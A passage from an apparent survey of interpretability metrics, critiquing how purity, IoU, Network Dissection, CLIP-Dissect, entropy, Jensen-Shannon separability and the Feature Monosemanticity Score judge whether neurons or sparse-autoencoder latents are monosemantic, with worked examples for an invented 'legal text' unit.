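| Category | Snippets counted | Purity | Share of dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | All active | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Professional | All active | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Legal | 100 strongest | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
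| Contracts | 100 strongest | 0.48 | 0.05 | 9.6 |

The split leaves the ratio almost unchanged, because contracts are half as common as legal text. The merge lowers the ratio slightly while raising purity. But we can't use the ratio to choose the list either. Over all active snippets, a category that consisted of just one of them would have a purity of 0.001 but a ratio of 10, the highest possible.

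The list can even change which concept comes first. If it separates contracts from rulings, and each accounts for 200 of the 1,000 active snippets, medical text comes first with 300. A unit whose strongest activations are nearly all on legal text would then count as a medical unit.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an example of how scores change when a label is too broad or too narrow. A neuron fires on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the right label is "pet". Purity is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and recall is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that activate the unit and carry the concept, divided by the number that do either or both. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", which makes it the only one of the three scores that is highest for "pet" alone.

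The same paper turns this into two tests, one that deletes half of a concept's labels at random and one that adds labels where the concept is absent. A sound score should drop in both. Only five of 18 scores passed, including IoU and average precision, and purity failed. Still, IoU can identify the right label only if that label is in the vocabulary. If "pet" is missing and the best available label is "dog", a perfect pet detector gets a mediocre score as a dog detector.

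The label "other" hides gaps of this kind. The invented unit is active on 300 "other" snippets, and its purity for legal text is 0.40 whether those are all insurance policies or are about 300 unrelated things. A missing concept could also span several existing labels. If all 1,000 active snippets were formal prose, adding that label would raise purity to 1.0. Dropping the "other" snippets as unlabelled raises the purity for legal text to 0.57 over all active snippets and to 1.0 among the strongest, although the unit itself has not changed.

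Formal definitions of monosemanticity can assume a given list of concepts. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) use a predefined set of concepts to divide all inputs into groups that do not overlap, and call a neuron monosemantic if it is active only on inputs from one group. With just one group, every neuron counts as monosemantic, but if every input is its own group, any neuron that is active on more than one input does not.

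### Network Dissection and its fixed dictionary

One response is to build a large vocabulary once and use it for every network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for image classifiers. Its dataset, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

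The units in these classifiers produce a small map of activations for each image, with one value per location. Bau and colleagues scored them in four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the IoU of the marked pixels and the pixels with that label, over the whole dataset.
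4. Take the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector for it if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The score for a layer is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

The 0.04 cut is lenient. If the marked area and the concept's area are the same size, a unit with an IoU of 0.04 counts as a "detector" even though its purity is only about 0.08, meaning that about 8% of the pixels it marks belong to the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cuts changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. This supports using the method to compare networks, but a label that passes the cut is weak evidence that a unit is monosemantic.

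The 0.5% quantile also limits how broad a concept can be. The marked area is so small that a concept covering more than about 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, however well the unit detects it. (The limit is approximate because Bau and colleagues skip images that have no label from the concept's category.) For the invented unit, the quantile selects 50 snippets, of which 47 or 48 are legal. The IoU is about 0.047 for legal text. Merging the categories into professional text, which raised purity, lowers the IoU to about 0.024. The unit therefore passes as a legal detector but fails if the list contains only the merged category.

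Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the activations of one layer, which kept all the information but replaced each unit with a mixture of units. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%. Random directions thus did much worse than real neurons on this score, although Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had found the two equally coherent. In a second check, Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit most. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where they accepted 82% of human-written descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to the vocabulary, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the units in the first layer. They also warn that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden.

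Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the result depends on the labelled images. They applied Network Dissection to a scene classifier using two parts of Broden separately, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Of the 123 neurons that counted as detectors with both, about half received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Neuron 239 was a pool-table detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a horse detector with Pascal (0.171). Neuron 257 changed from "tent" (0.042) to "bus" (0.279).

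Such neurons could be polysemantic. Ramaswamy and colleagues think they are not, because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both of their concepts. But this check can miss polysemantic neurons. If horses are rare in ADE20k, a neuron that detects both horses and pool tables will have most of its strongest activations there on pool tables, so its IoU for horses will be low. The frequency of some concepts does differ this much between the two datasets: dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

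Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images that resemble the network's training data. With other images, neurons can score well on concepts unrelated to the network's task. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) scored a bird-species classifier on ADE20k. The concepts that best matched the neurons' highest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, which is eight times the Network Dissection threshold.

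*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports 19 confirmed neurons with the ADE20k dataset and 32 with SUN2012, but the two runs also used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

### Any word as a concept

Pixel labels take a lot of work to produce, so a list of 1,197 concepts is hard to extend. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids them by using CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. CLIP first rates how well every word on a list fits every image in a collection. The method then records the neuron's average activation on each image and gives the neuron the word whose ratings best match those activations. The images need no labels, and changing the vocabulary only requires editing a text file.

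Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. They measured how close in meaning the chosen word was to the class name, with 1 for identical. For the same neurons and images, the average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.42 with 3,000 common English words, 0.47 with 10,000, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the 1,000 class names themselves. The list of class names was the shortest but did best because it contained the right answers, and nobody has such a list for hidden neurons.

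A longer concept list can also lower the score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron by a weighted sum of concepts and measures the correlation between its real activations and those predicted from the description. The average correlation was 0.338 with 1,000 class names, 0.377 with 8,438 concepts and 0.356 with 20,000 common words. The longest list may have been noisier, and it lacked some of the precise class names.

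When an image–text model rates the concepts, the label also depends on how those ratings are matched to the neuron's activations. With the class names as the concept list, Oikarinen and Weng's preferred matching method found the right class for 95% of the neurons, while plain cosine similarity found it for 16%. The image–text model also introduces errors. CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that probably detects blue "underwater". Because CLIP can rate words that fit none of the images, the method correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons using a collection with no dogs in it. A label obtained this way doesn't measure purity, since there are no dog images to count.

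### Logical combinations

A unit may respond to something that no single word on the list describes. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore let Network Dissection combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from single concepts, adds one at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. For the 512-unit layer they studied in a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit was labeled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, but a longer formula with an IoU of 0.17 showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The formulas also distinguished between units that had shared a label, such as the 15 units labeled "pool table".

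Longer formulas include the shorter ones as options, so allowing them can only raise the best achievable IoU or leave it unchanged. "A OR B OR C" fits even a thoroughly polysemantic unit very well, so the increase in IoU is not evidence that the units are more monosemantic than they seemed. For the invented unit, "legal OR medical" raises the IoU over all active snippets from 0.25 to 0.30. It selects exactly the same snippets as "professional text", so whether it counts as two concepts or one depends on whether the vocabulary has a single term for the combination.

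Mu and Andreas had to settle this by inspecting units themselves. They judged that 69% of 128 units responded to a meaningful combination and 31% to at least some unrelated things. They put the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" in the meaningful group because the unit seems to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, although the formula alone would make the unit look polysemantic.

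The number of possible formulas is also a problem. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and notes that the step-by-step search may miss the best formula. Any report of the score should therefore include the maximum formula length and the search width.

La Rosa and Gilpin combine formulas with an open vocabulary. The user writes lists of concepts, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears. Some neurons had poorly fitting labels such as "trade name" because "shop" was missing from the list, and adding it raised the IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that such corrections are safe, since the search discards a concept that doesn't fit. But this also makes revisions much more likely to raise a score than lower it, so the final score for a revised list needs to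 be computed on new images.

### The selectivity share

The scores so far judge each concept separately. Two papers from 2026 instead measure how much of a unit's total association with all the concepts belongs to one of them. They are Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, and Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*. If $m_{ij}$ is the strength of association between unit $i$ and concept $j$, the selectivity share is

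$$s_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} m_{ic}}$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts. Both papers start from mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about whether an input has the label. *ConceptTracer* rescales it to between 0 and 1. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* compares it across neurons, and gives a high value when few neurons have as much mutual information with that concept.

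With plain mutual information and the list legal, medical and cooking, the invented unit has a share of 0.58 for legal text. Cooking gets 0.14 although the unit never fires on it, because activity reveals that a snippet is *not* about cooking. Adding another topic of the same size on which the unit never fires would lower the legal share to 0.51. Adding a synonym for "legal" would lower it to 0.37. If we split legal text into contracts and rulings, contracts get 0.27 and medical text leads with 0.31. (Rescaling the mutual information, as *ConceptTracer* does, could put contracts narrowly back in front.)

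Both papers point out that smaller concept sets tend to give higher shares. A unit associated equally with all $C$ concepts has a share of $1/C$, which is 0.042 for 24 concepts and 0.003 for 354. *ConceptTracer* shows the effect in TabPFN, a model for tables of data, using hospital diagnosis codes as concepts. The codes form a hierarchy in which signs and symptoms include shock, which includes cardiogenic shock. The significant results fell into two clusters, with higher shares for the 24 broadest codes than for the 282 intermediate and 354 narrow ones. Knauer and colleagues attribute the gap to the formula.

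Significance tests correct for some of this. Knauer and Rodner derive the probability that a unit with no preference would reach a share of at least $s$ by chance:

$$p = (1 - s)^{C-1}$$

A share of 0.5 has a $p$ of 0.25 when the vocabulary has three concepts and about 0.0000001 when it has 24. Knauer and Rodner then correct for the number of neurons and concepts tested. In two of four prediction tasks, the best neuron–concept pair was significant, with shares of 0.73 and 0.62. The formula assumes that a unit's associations with different concepts are independent, which they acknowledge is wrong for nested diagnosis codes.

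*ConceptTracer* replaces the formula with a permutation test. It shuffles the sets of codes among patients, keeping each set intact, so the codes stay related to each other but lose any relation to the activations. It recomputes the scores after each of many shuffles and compares each real score with the largest shuffled scores, which corrects for the number of neuron–concept pairs. Fewer than 1% of the neurons scored significantly on both strength of association and share.

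This test handles related labels and long lists properly, but it doesn't correct for a missing concept or make a share from 24 concepts comparable with one from 354. It also tests whether the unit's responses differ from chance, not whether the unit has a single meaning. A unit that responds equally to two concepts out of 24, and to nothing else, has two meanings, yet its share of 0.5 for each is overwhelming evidence against chance by Knauer and Rodner's formula. Purity has the same problem. With shuffled labels, about 100 of the invented unit's active snippets would be legal and about 200 professional, give or take a dozen. The real counts are 400 and 700, so both vocabularies pass easily and the test doesn't help to choose between them.

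### Is there a natural level of detail?

Nobody has shown that concepts have one correct size. SAEs don't establish one either, because larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into narrower ones. La Rosa and Gilpin described one neuron in their bird classifier by species and colour, then by body parts. Both descriptions fitted, but a mixture of the two fitted best.

It is easier to test whether the unit itself distinguishes the subcategories. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) measures this in networks trained only on broad classes, such as flowers. For each neuron, it compares the activations on one subclass, such as orchids, with those on the other flowers. By this standard, splitting the invented unit's legal text into contracts and rulings is pointless, because the unit responds to both almost identically. Whether to merge legal and medical text depends on the activation strength.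 The unit is weakly active on 305 legal and 300 medical snippets, but strongly active on 95 legal snippets and no medical ones. The appropriate concept for this unit is therefore "legal" at high activations and something broader at low ones, which is a reason to choose the vocabulary and the threshold together.

It is best to fix the concept list before looking at any unit, and to choose each unit's label using different data from those used to score it. Otherwise, a longer list makes a good match by luck more likely. A published score should come with the number of concepts, their source, how common each one is in the data, and how many inputs fall under "other". Some of the active inputs under "other" are also worth reading. Short lists are better if people do the labelling. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had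 8 to check, but 57% when they had 32.

The last step is to compute the score again with a coarser and a finer list, and to publish all three results.

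## Entropy and separation of activation distributions

Purity depends only on the most common label's share of the activating set. If half of a unit's activating examples are legal text and half are medical text, its purity is 0.50. Its purity is also 0.50 if the non-legal half is split evenly among 50 topics. Entropy distinguishes these cases because it takes every label into account.

### Label entropy and the effective number of concepts

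Write $p_c$ for the share of the activating set that carries concept $c$. The entropy of the labels, in bits, and the effective number of concepts are

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = 2^H$$

Entropy measures how uncertain an input's label is, given that the unit is active on that input. It is 0 if all the active inputs have the same label. The effective number is the number of equally common concepts that would give the same entropy. It is 2 for the half-legal, half-medical unit and 14 for the unit with 50 minor topics.

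The invented unit's 1,000 active snippets are 40% legal, 30% medical and 30% other, which gives $0.529 + 0.521 + 0.521 = 1.57$ bits, or 3.0 concepts. As with purity, the result depends on the counting method. The last column shows the results for a unit that fires at random.

| What counts | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Effective number for a random unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All active snippets | 1.57 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
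| 100 strongest snippets | 0.29 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| All active snippets, weighted by activation | 1.43 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All active snippets, corrected for concept frequency | 1.25 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Without a correction, the random unit seems to have fewer meanings than the invented one (2.6 against 3.0), because 70% of the snippets it fires on are "other". The correction replaces each $p_c$ with the share of concept $c$'s inputs on which the unit is active, then rescales these shares to add to 1. The invented unit is active on 40% of legal snippets, 30% of medical ones, none of the cooking ones and 4% of the rest. After rescaling, these shares become 0.54, 0.40, 0 and 0.06. The random unit is active on the same share of every concept, so it gets the maximum of 4.

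The corrected entropy is best for describing the unit itself, since adding more legal text to the dataset doesn't change it. The uncorrected entropy measures how many kinds of text the unit's firing could indicate in one particular dataset. Weighting by activation shows which concepts make up the unit's total output, while the top 100 show only what its strongest activations have in common.

A unit can have an effective number of 2 without having two meanings. For example, a unit that is active on one concept 90% of the time, with the other 10% spread evenly over 40 others, scores 2.0. That pattern looks more like one meaning plus noise, so the largest shares are worth printing next to the number.

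Entropy is also too low when a unit has few active inputs. If a unit fires on only two randomly chosen snippets from the invented dataset, there is a 52% chance that they have the same label, which makes the unit appear perfectly monosemantic. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the entropy for the same number of active inputs gives a null baseline.

### High entropy with a single meaning

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, computed label entropy for an SAE with 49,152 latents trained on CLIP's image encoder. For each latent, they took the images that activated it most, added up the activations for each ImageNet class, and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares. Many high-entropy latents that fired rarely and weakly were uninterpretable. Among the interpretable latents, those with low entropy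 represented something specific, such as a single class, but some with high entropy represented a visual style shared by images from many classes.

Label entropy therefore also has the vocabulary problem. A latent that responded equally to all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet would have an effective number of 118, although "dog" describes it perfectly. Lim and colleagues partly allow for this by also reporting the standard deviation of the numeric class labels, which tend to be close together for related ImageNet classes. The label "other" can make the effective number too low, because it groups unrelated things. If the invented unit's 300 "other" snippets were about 300 different things and each had its own label, the unit's effective number over all active snippets would be about 16 instead of 3.0.

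In language models, the identity of each token can serve as its label, so no separate labelling is needed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this approach for SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They summed each latent's activation on each distinct token in its top examples, then computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. SAEs trained on models with randomised weights tended to have lower entropy, because their latents fired on only one or a few tokens. Selecting dictionaries for low token entropy would therefore tend to favour those from random networks.

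*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports similar variety among SAE latents, using the unweighted entropy of the tokens on which each latent is active. Latents that depended on the SAE's random training seed ranged from punctuation to short fragments of words. Those stable across seeds ranged from single words to broader concepts that can be expressed in many ways. Token entropy measures variety of wording, so a latent that represents a single concept can still have high entropy.

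The entropy of a unit's *activation values* is a different quantity, which measures sparsity and not meaning. It is low for any unit that is nearly always off. The invented unit has activation 0 on 90% of snippets, 2 on 9% and 10 on 1%, which gives an entropy of 0.52 bits. Shuffling these values among the snippets would destroy the unit's connection to legal text but leave this entropy unchanged. Routing entropy, used for mixture-of-experts models, is also different. It measures how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts.

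### The Jensen-Shannon separability score

Purity and label entropy are computed from the concepts found in the inputs that activate a unit. Another approach is to examine, for each concept, how the unit's activations are distributed over the inputs that carry it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) built a score from how far these distributions differ.

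Let $f_i(x)$ be the distribution of the unit's activation on inputs with concept $i$, and let there be $k$ concepts. Their average is $M(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i(x)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of this average minus the average of the separate entropies:

$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)$$

To see why this measures separation, suppose someone picks a concept at random, with equal chances, and then picks an input that carries it. $H(M)$ is our uncertainty about the unit's activation before we learn the concept, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between concept and activation. If all the distributions are identical, it is 0. If none of them overlap, the activation identifies the concept with certainty, and the divergence reaches its maximum of $\log_2 k$ bits. Fereidouni and colleagues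 divide by this maximum and take the square root to get a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 k}}$$

For the invented unit, with one bin for each of its three activation values, the distributions are:

| Concept | Activation 0 | Activation 2 | Activation 10 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | 0.600 | 0.305 | 0.095 | 1.287 |
| Medical | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.881 |
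| Cooking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0.957 | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.260 |
| Average distribution | 0.814 | 0.162 | 0.024 | 0.795 |

The four separate entropies average 0.607 bits, so the divergence is $0.795 - 0.607 = 0.188$ bits. Dividing by the maximum for four concepts, 2 bits, and taking the square root gives $\sqrt{0.188/2} \approx 0.31$. The square root makes small values look larger, but the activation supplies only about 9% of the information needed to identify the concept.

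Every concept has equal weight, whatever its share of the dataset, so adding more legal text would not change the score. The score still depends on which concepts are included, and leaving out "other" raises it to 0.35. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, consider the need for external labels the main limitation of this kind of score.

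### Results for language models and their SAEs

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to the language model Gemma-2-2B and four SAEs, two with about 16,000 latents and two with about 65,000. At each width, one SAE was sparser, with fewer latents active at a time. A layer's result is the average score of all its units. The five datasets have labels for parts of speech, news topics, emotions, types of Wikipedia entry (DBpedia) and types of named entity.

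| Dataset (number of concepts) | Base model | 16,000 latents, 116 active | 16,000 latents, 285 active | 65,000 latents, 93 active | 65,000 latents, 197 active |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.549 |
| AG News (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.709 | 0.626 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.389 | 0.446 | 0.407 |
| DBpedia (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.543 | 0.680 | 0.644 |
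| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

Every SAE scores higher than the base model on every dataset, and among SAEs of equal width, the sparser one always scores higher. An SAE for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also scores higher than its base model on all five datasets, for example 0.718 compared with 0.436 on DBpedia.

The results were less regular in the first version of the paper, which Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. It used two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST-2, instead of parts of speech and named entities, and covered more levels of sparsity. Reducing the number of active latents from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18% on SST-2, and reducing it from 48 to 15 lowered the score by 11.5% on IMDB. A wider dictionary didn't always help either. On SST-2, the base model scored 0.183, the SAE with 16,000 latents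 scored 0.386, and the SAE with 65,000 scored 0.219. The abstract included a warning that greater sparsity does not always improve separability. The later version omits both the sentiment datasets and the warning, so its regular pattern may not hold for other datasets or for very sparse SAEs.

Small differences between SAEs deserve little weight. On Emotions, the wider of the two sparser SAEs scored 0.427 against the narrower one's 0.431 in the first version, but 0.446 against 0.431 in the second.

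### Units that the score misjudges

The next table uses simple cases with three concepts (legal, medical and cooking) and 1,000 snippets per concept to show what the score rewards. It compares the effective number of concepts with the separability calculated from distributions that include inputs on which the unit is off.

| When the unit fires | Effective number | Separability by the formula |
|---|---:|---:|
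| At 10 on legal, 5 on medical and 1 on cooking | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| At 10 on every snippet | 3.0 | 0 |
| At 10 on every legal snippet and nothing else | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| At 10 on one legal snippet and nothing else | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| At 10 on one legal and one medical snippet | 2.0 | 0.02 |

The unit with three levels gets a perfect score although it responds to all three concepts, while a flawless detector for legal text gets only 0.76 because its activation doesn't distinguish medical text from cooking. This penalty grows with the number of concepts. A flawless detector for one concept scores 1 if there are two concepts, 0.64 if there are four and 0.31 if there are 14. The average neuron in Gemma-2-2B, at 0.405 on DBpedia, therefore scores higher than a flawless detector for one of DBpedia's 14 classes.

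In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used mutual information alongside their selectivity index because they expected it to highlight units with information about several classes. In image classifiers, batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made units less selective for single classes but increased their mutual information with the class. The Jensen-Shannon score is a rescaled mutual information, so it too can rise while units become less selective.

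Fereidouni and colleagues avoid penalizing flawless detectors by assigning a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. This raises the detector's score from 0.76 to 1, but it also gives a perfect score to the latent that fired on a single legal snippet. If that latent then fires once on a medical snippet, its score drops from 1 to 0.02, while one mistake lowers a flawless detector's score from 1 to 0.76.

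The convention could account for a good part of the difference between SAEs and base models, because SAE latents are often rare and the neurons in Gemma-2-2B are dense. If 36% of the latents in the sparser 16,000-latent SAE fired on only one DBpedia class and received a 1, and the rest scored the same as the base model's neurons, the average would be 0.621, the published figure. The wider SAE's average of 0.680 would require a share of 46%. The published averages don't separate latents that received a 1 by convention from those that scored high without it, so it is unclear how close this is to what happened. In their concept-erasure experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs because such sparse activity rules out a meaningful intervention. The same reasoning would support requiring a minimum number of active inputs for the separability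 score.

Sparser SAEs did not score higher on the sentiment datasets, although they should have if the convention were the whole explanation. Latents that never fire may be part of the reason. The formula gives them 0 because their activation is zero under every concept, and wide or very sparse dictionaries can contain many of them. A layer average should therefore be reported with the number of latents that never fired and the number that received a 1 by convention.

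### Bins and small samples

Real activations are continuous, so computing the score requires estimating each distribution, most simply with a histogram. Wide bins hide differences, so merging bins can lower the score but never raise it. For example, the invented unit's score falls from 0.31 to 0.29 if its activations of 2 and 10 share a bin.

Narrow bins are a bigger risk because they inflate the score. If no two inputs share a bin, the concepts' distributions don't overlap and any unit scores 1. The error is large well before that point. For a unit whose activations are unrelated to four concepts, with 2,500 snippets per concept, the correct score is 0, but a plain histogram gives about 0.05 with 20 equally full bins, 0.15 with 200 and 0.35 with 1,000.

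Fereidouni and colleagues use 2,048 equal-width bins to estimate densities in their intervention method, which relies on the same distributions as the score. They smooth the histogram with a kernel, spreading each bin's count over its neighbours, which should remove much of this error. They describe the number of bins as a trade-off between accuracy and computation, but with limited data, more bins also make the estimate fit more noise unless the smoothing is wide enough. Their training data ranged from 120,000 texts for four news topics to 16,000 for six emotions, so the amount per concept varied greatly.

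A permutation test like the one in *ConceptTracer* shows how much of a score is noise, if the bins, the smoothing and the number of inputs per concept stay the same. A latent with three active inputs will often score 1 by convention even with shuffled labels, so the test also reveals scores based on very few activations.

### Should separable responses count as one meaning?

Fereidouni and colleagues' score can be high for a unit that responds to several concepts, and they think it should be. They started with a simpler measure, the overlap between the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept. For parts of speech, all four concepts shared about 38% of these units in the base model and about 18% in the SAE with 16,000 latents. This count treats all shared units as equally mixed, but when they plotted the activations, some shared units had nearly the same distribution for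 every concept, while others had a clearly separate range for each. They argue that a unit with separate ranges may still count as monosemantic, because its activation shows which concept is present. Separate ranges also make it possible to suppress one concept's range without changing the others, and in their erasure experiment, suppression was more selective where separability was higher.

This is a good argument for measuring separability, but a weaker one for calling it monosemanticity. The activation identifies the concept only if each input has exactly one, as in DBpedia, where every text belongs to a single class, but ordinary text mixes concepts. If a unit's activation is 10 on legal text and 5 on medical text, an activation of 5 could also come from a passage that is only slightly about law. The label distributions also don't show how the unit would respond to a text that is both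 legal and medical, such as a contract between two hospitals.

An SAE latent adds the same direction to the reconstruction at every activation level, even if different levels correspond to different concepts. An activation of 10 adds twice as much of that direction as an activation of 5. Later layers could respond differently to the two amounts, but that needs a separate test.

The argument is strongest for a unit that represents one concept by degrees. A unit for formality might be high on contracts, moderate on news reports and low on chat messages. It would have high separability and only one meaning, but its label entropy would suggest three. However, a unit that responded to three unrelated concepts at the same three levels would get exactly the same scores. One could distinguish the two cases by collecting texts whose formality varies within each category, such as casual contracts and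 formal chat messages, and checking whether the activation follows the formality or the category.

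## Whether one unit holds the whole concept

Purity, entropy and separability each describe one unit at a time. A unit can score well on them even when other units also carry its concept or cover cases it misses. For example, the Arabic-script latent did not fire on some instances of "al-" where a different latent did. Anyone who wants to monitor a concept through a single unit needs to know how much of the concept other units carry.

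### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025) introduces a score built around this problem, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). The method starts from a concept and looks for the latents that predict it. Half the texts contain the concept and half don't, so guessing is right half the time. Decision trees then classify the texts through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one latent.

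1. Train a tree on all the latents. Its first test uses the most informative latent, and the accuracy of that test alone is the capacity, $a_0$.
2. Remove that latent, train a new tree, and record the accuracy of its first test, $a_1$.
3. Go back to the original tree and record its accuracy $b_i$ as it takes in $i$ further latents, until it is nearly perfect.

The score combines a local part from step 2 with a global part from step 3:

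$$\text{local} = 2(a_0 - a_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_0), \qquad \text{FMS} = a_0 \cdot \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

The local part is high if no other latent can replace the best one. The global part is high if adding more latents to the best one helps little. The score is 1 if one latent detects the concept perfectly and the others carry no information about it. For several concepts, FMS is the average of their scores. A variant, FMS@5, removes the best five latents in step 2 instead of only the best one.

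Härle and colleagues illustrate the score with an SAE that had a capacity of 0.75, a local part of 0.10 and a global part of 0.79. These values give $0.75 \times (0.10 + 0.79) / 2 \approx 0.33$, but the published score is 0.34, probably because the three inputs are averages. They match a pretrained SAE's average results on three datasets, where its scores were 0.37, 0.42 and 0.24, which average 0.34.

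The global part of 0.79 is poor, because the lowest possible value here was 0.75. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the average gain cannot exceed $1 - a_0$, and the global part cannot fall below the capacity. An average gain of 0.21 means that accuracy averaged 0.96 once the tree could use more latents, so other latents held most of the information that the best latent missed.

For the invented unit, the accuracy on balanced data is the average of its recall and specificity for legal text, $(0.40 + 0.933)/2 \approx 0.667$. Suppose a second latent reaches 0.65. The local part is then only $2 \times (0.667 - 0.65) \approx 0.03$. (On balanced data, this is the same as the difference between the two latents' informedness, 0.33 and 0.30.)

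The local part doesn't show whether the second latent repeats the first or complements it. Suppose the second latent fires on 300 legal snippets and nothing else. If those 300 are spread evenly over the 400 that the invented unit already catches, adding the second latent doesn't raise accuracy, so the global part is 1 and FMS is 0.34. If they are among the 600 that the invented unit misses, accuracy rises to 0.82. If no further latents raise it, the global part is 0.85 and FMS is 0.29.

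### Results for ordinary and guided autoencoders

Härle and colleagues used the score to test a new kind of SAE called the guided SAE. It reserves one latent for each labelled concept. That latent's activation lies between 0 and 1, and training penalises any difference between it and the label. They trained guided and ordinary SAEs, each with 24,576 latents, on activations from Llama-3-8B. The concepts were toxic language, Shakespeare's style as opposed to modern versions of the same text, and 24 types of private information, such as names and phone numbers.

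| Concept | SAE | Capacity | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Writing style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Writing style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Privacy (24 types) | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Privacy (24 types) | Guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

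On average, the ordinary SAEs needed 41 latents to match the accuracy of one guided latent. For usernames, phone numbers and IP addresses, they needed more than 750. The guided latents had an advantage because their training used labels for the same concepts that the test measured.

The ordinary SAEs may also be a weak comparison. They allowed 2,048 latents to be active on each token, which is a lot for an SAE, and were trained on the three small datasets. The pretrained SAE from the example, which was trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, scored 0.42 on toxicity without any guidance, higher than the guided SAE's 0.37. Härle and colleagues then added guidance by training the pretrained SAE further with labels, which raised its scores to 0.49 on toxicity, 0.46 on style and 0.33 on privacy.

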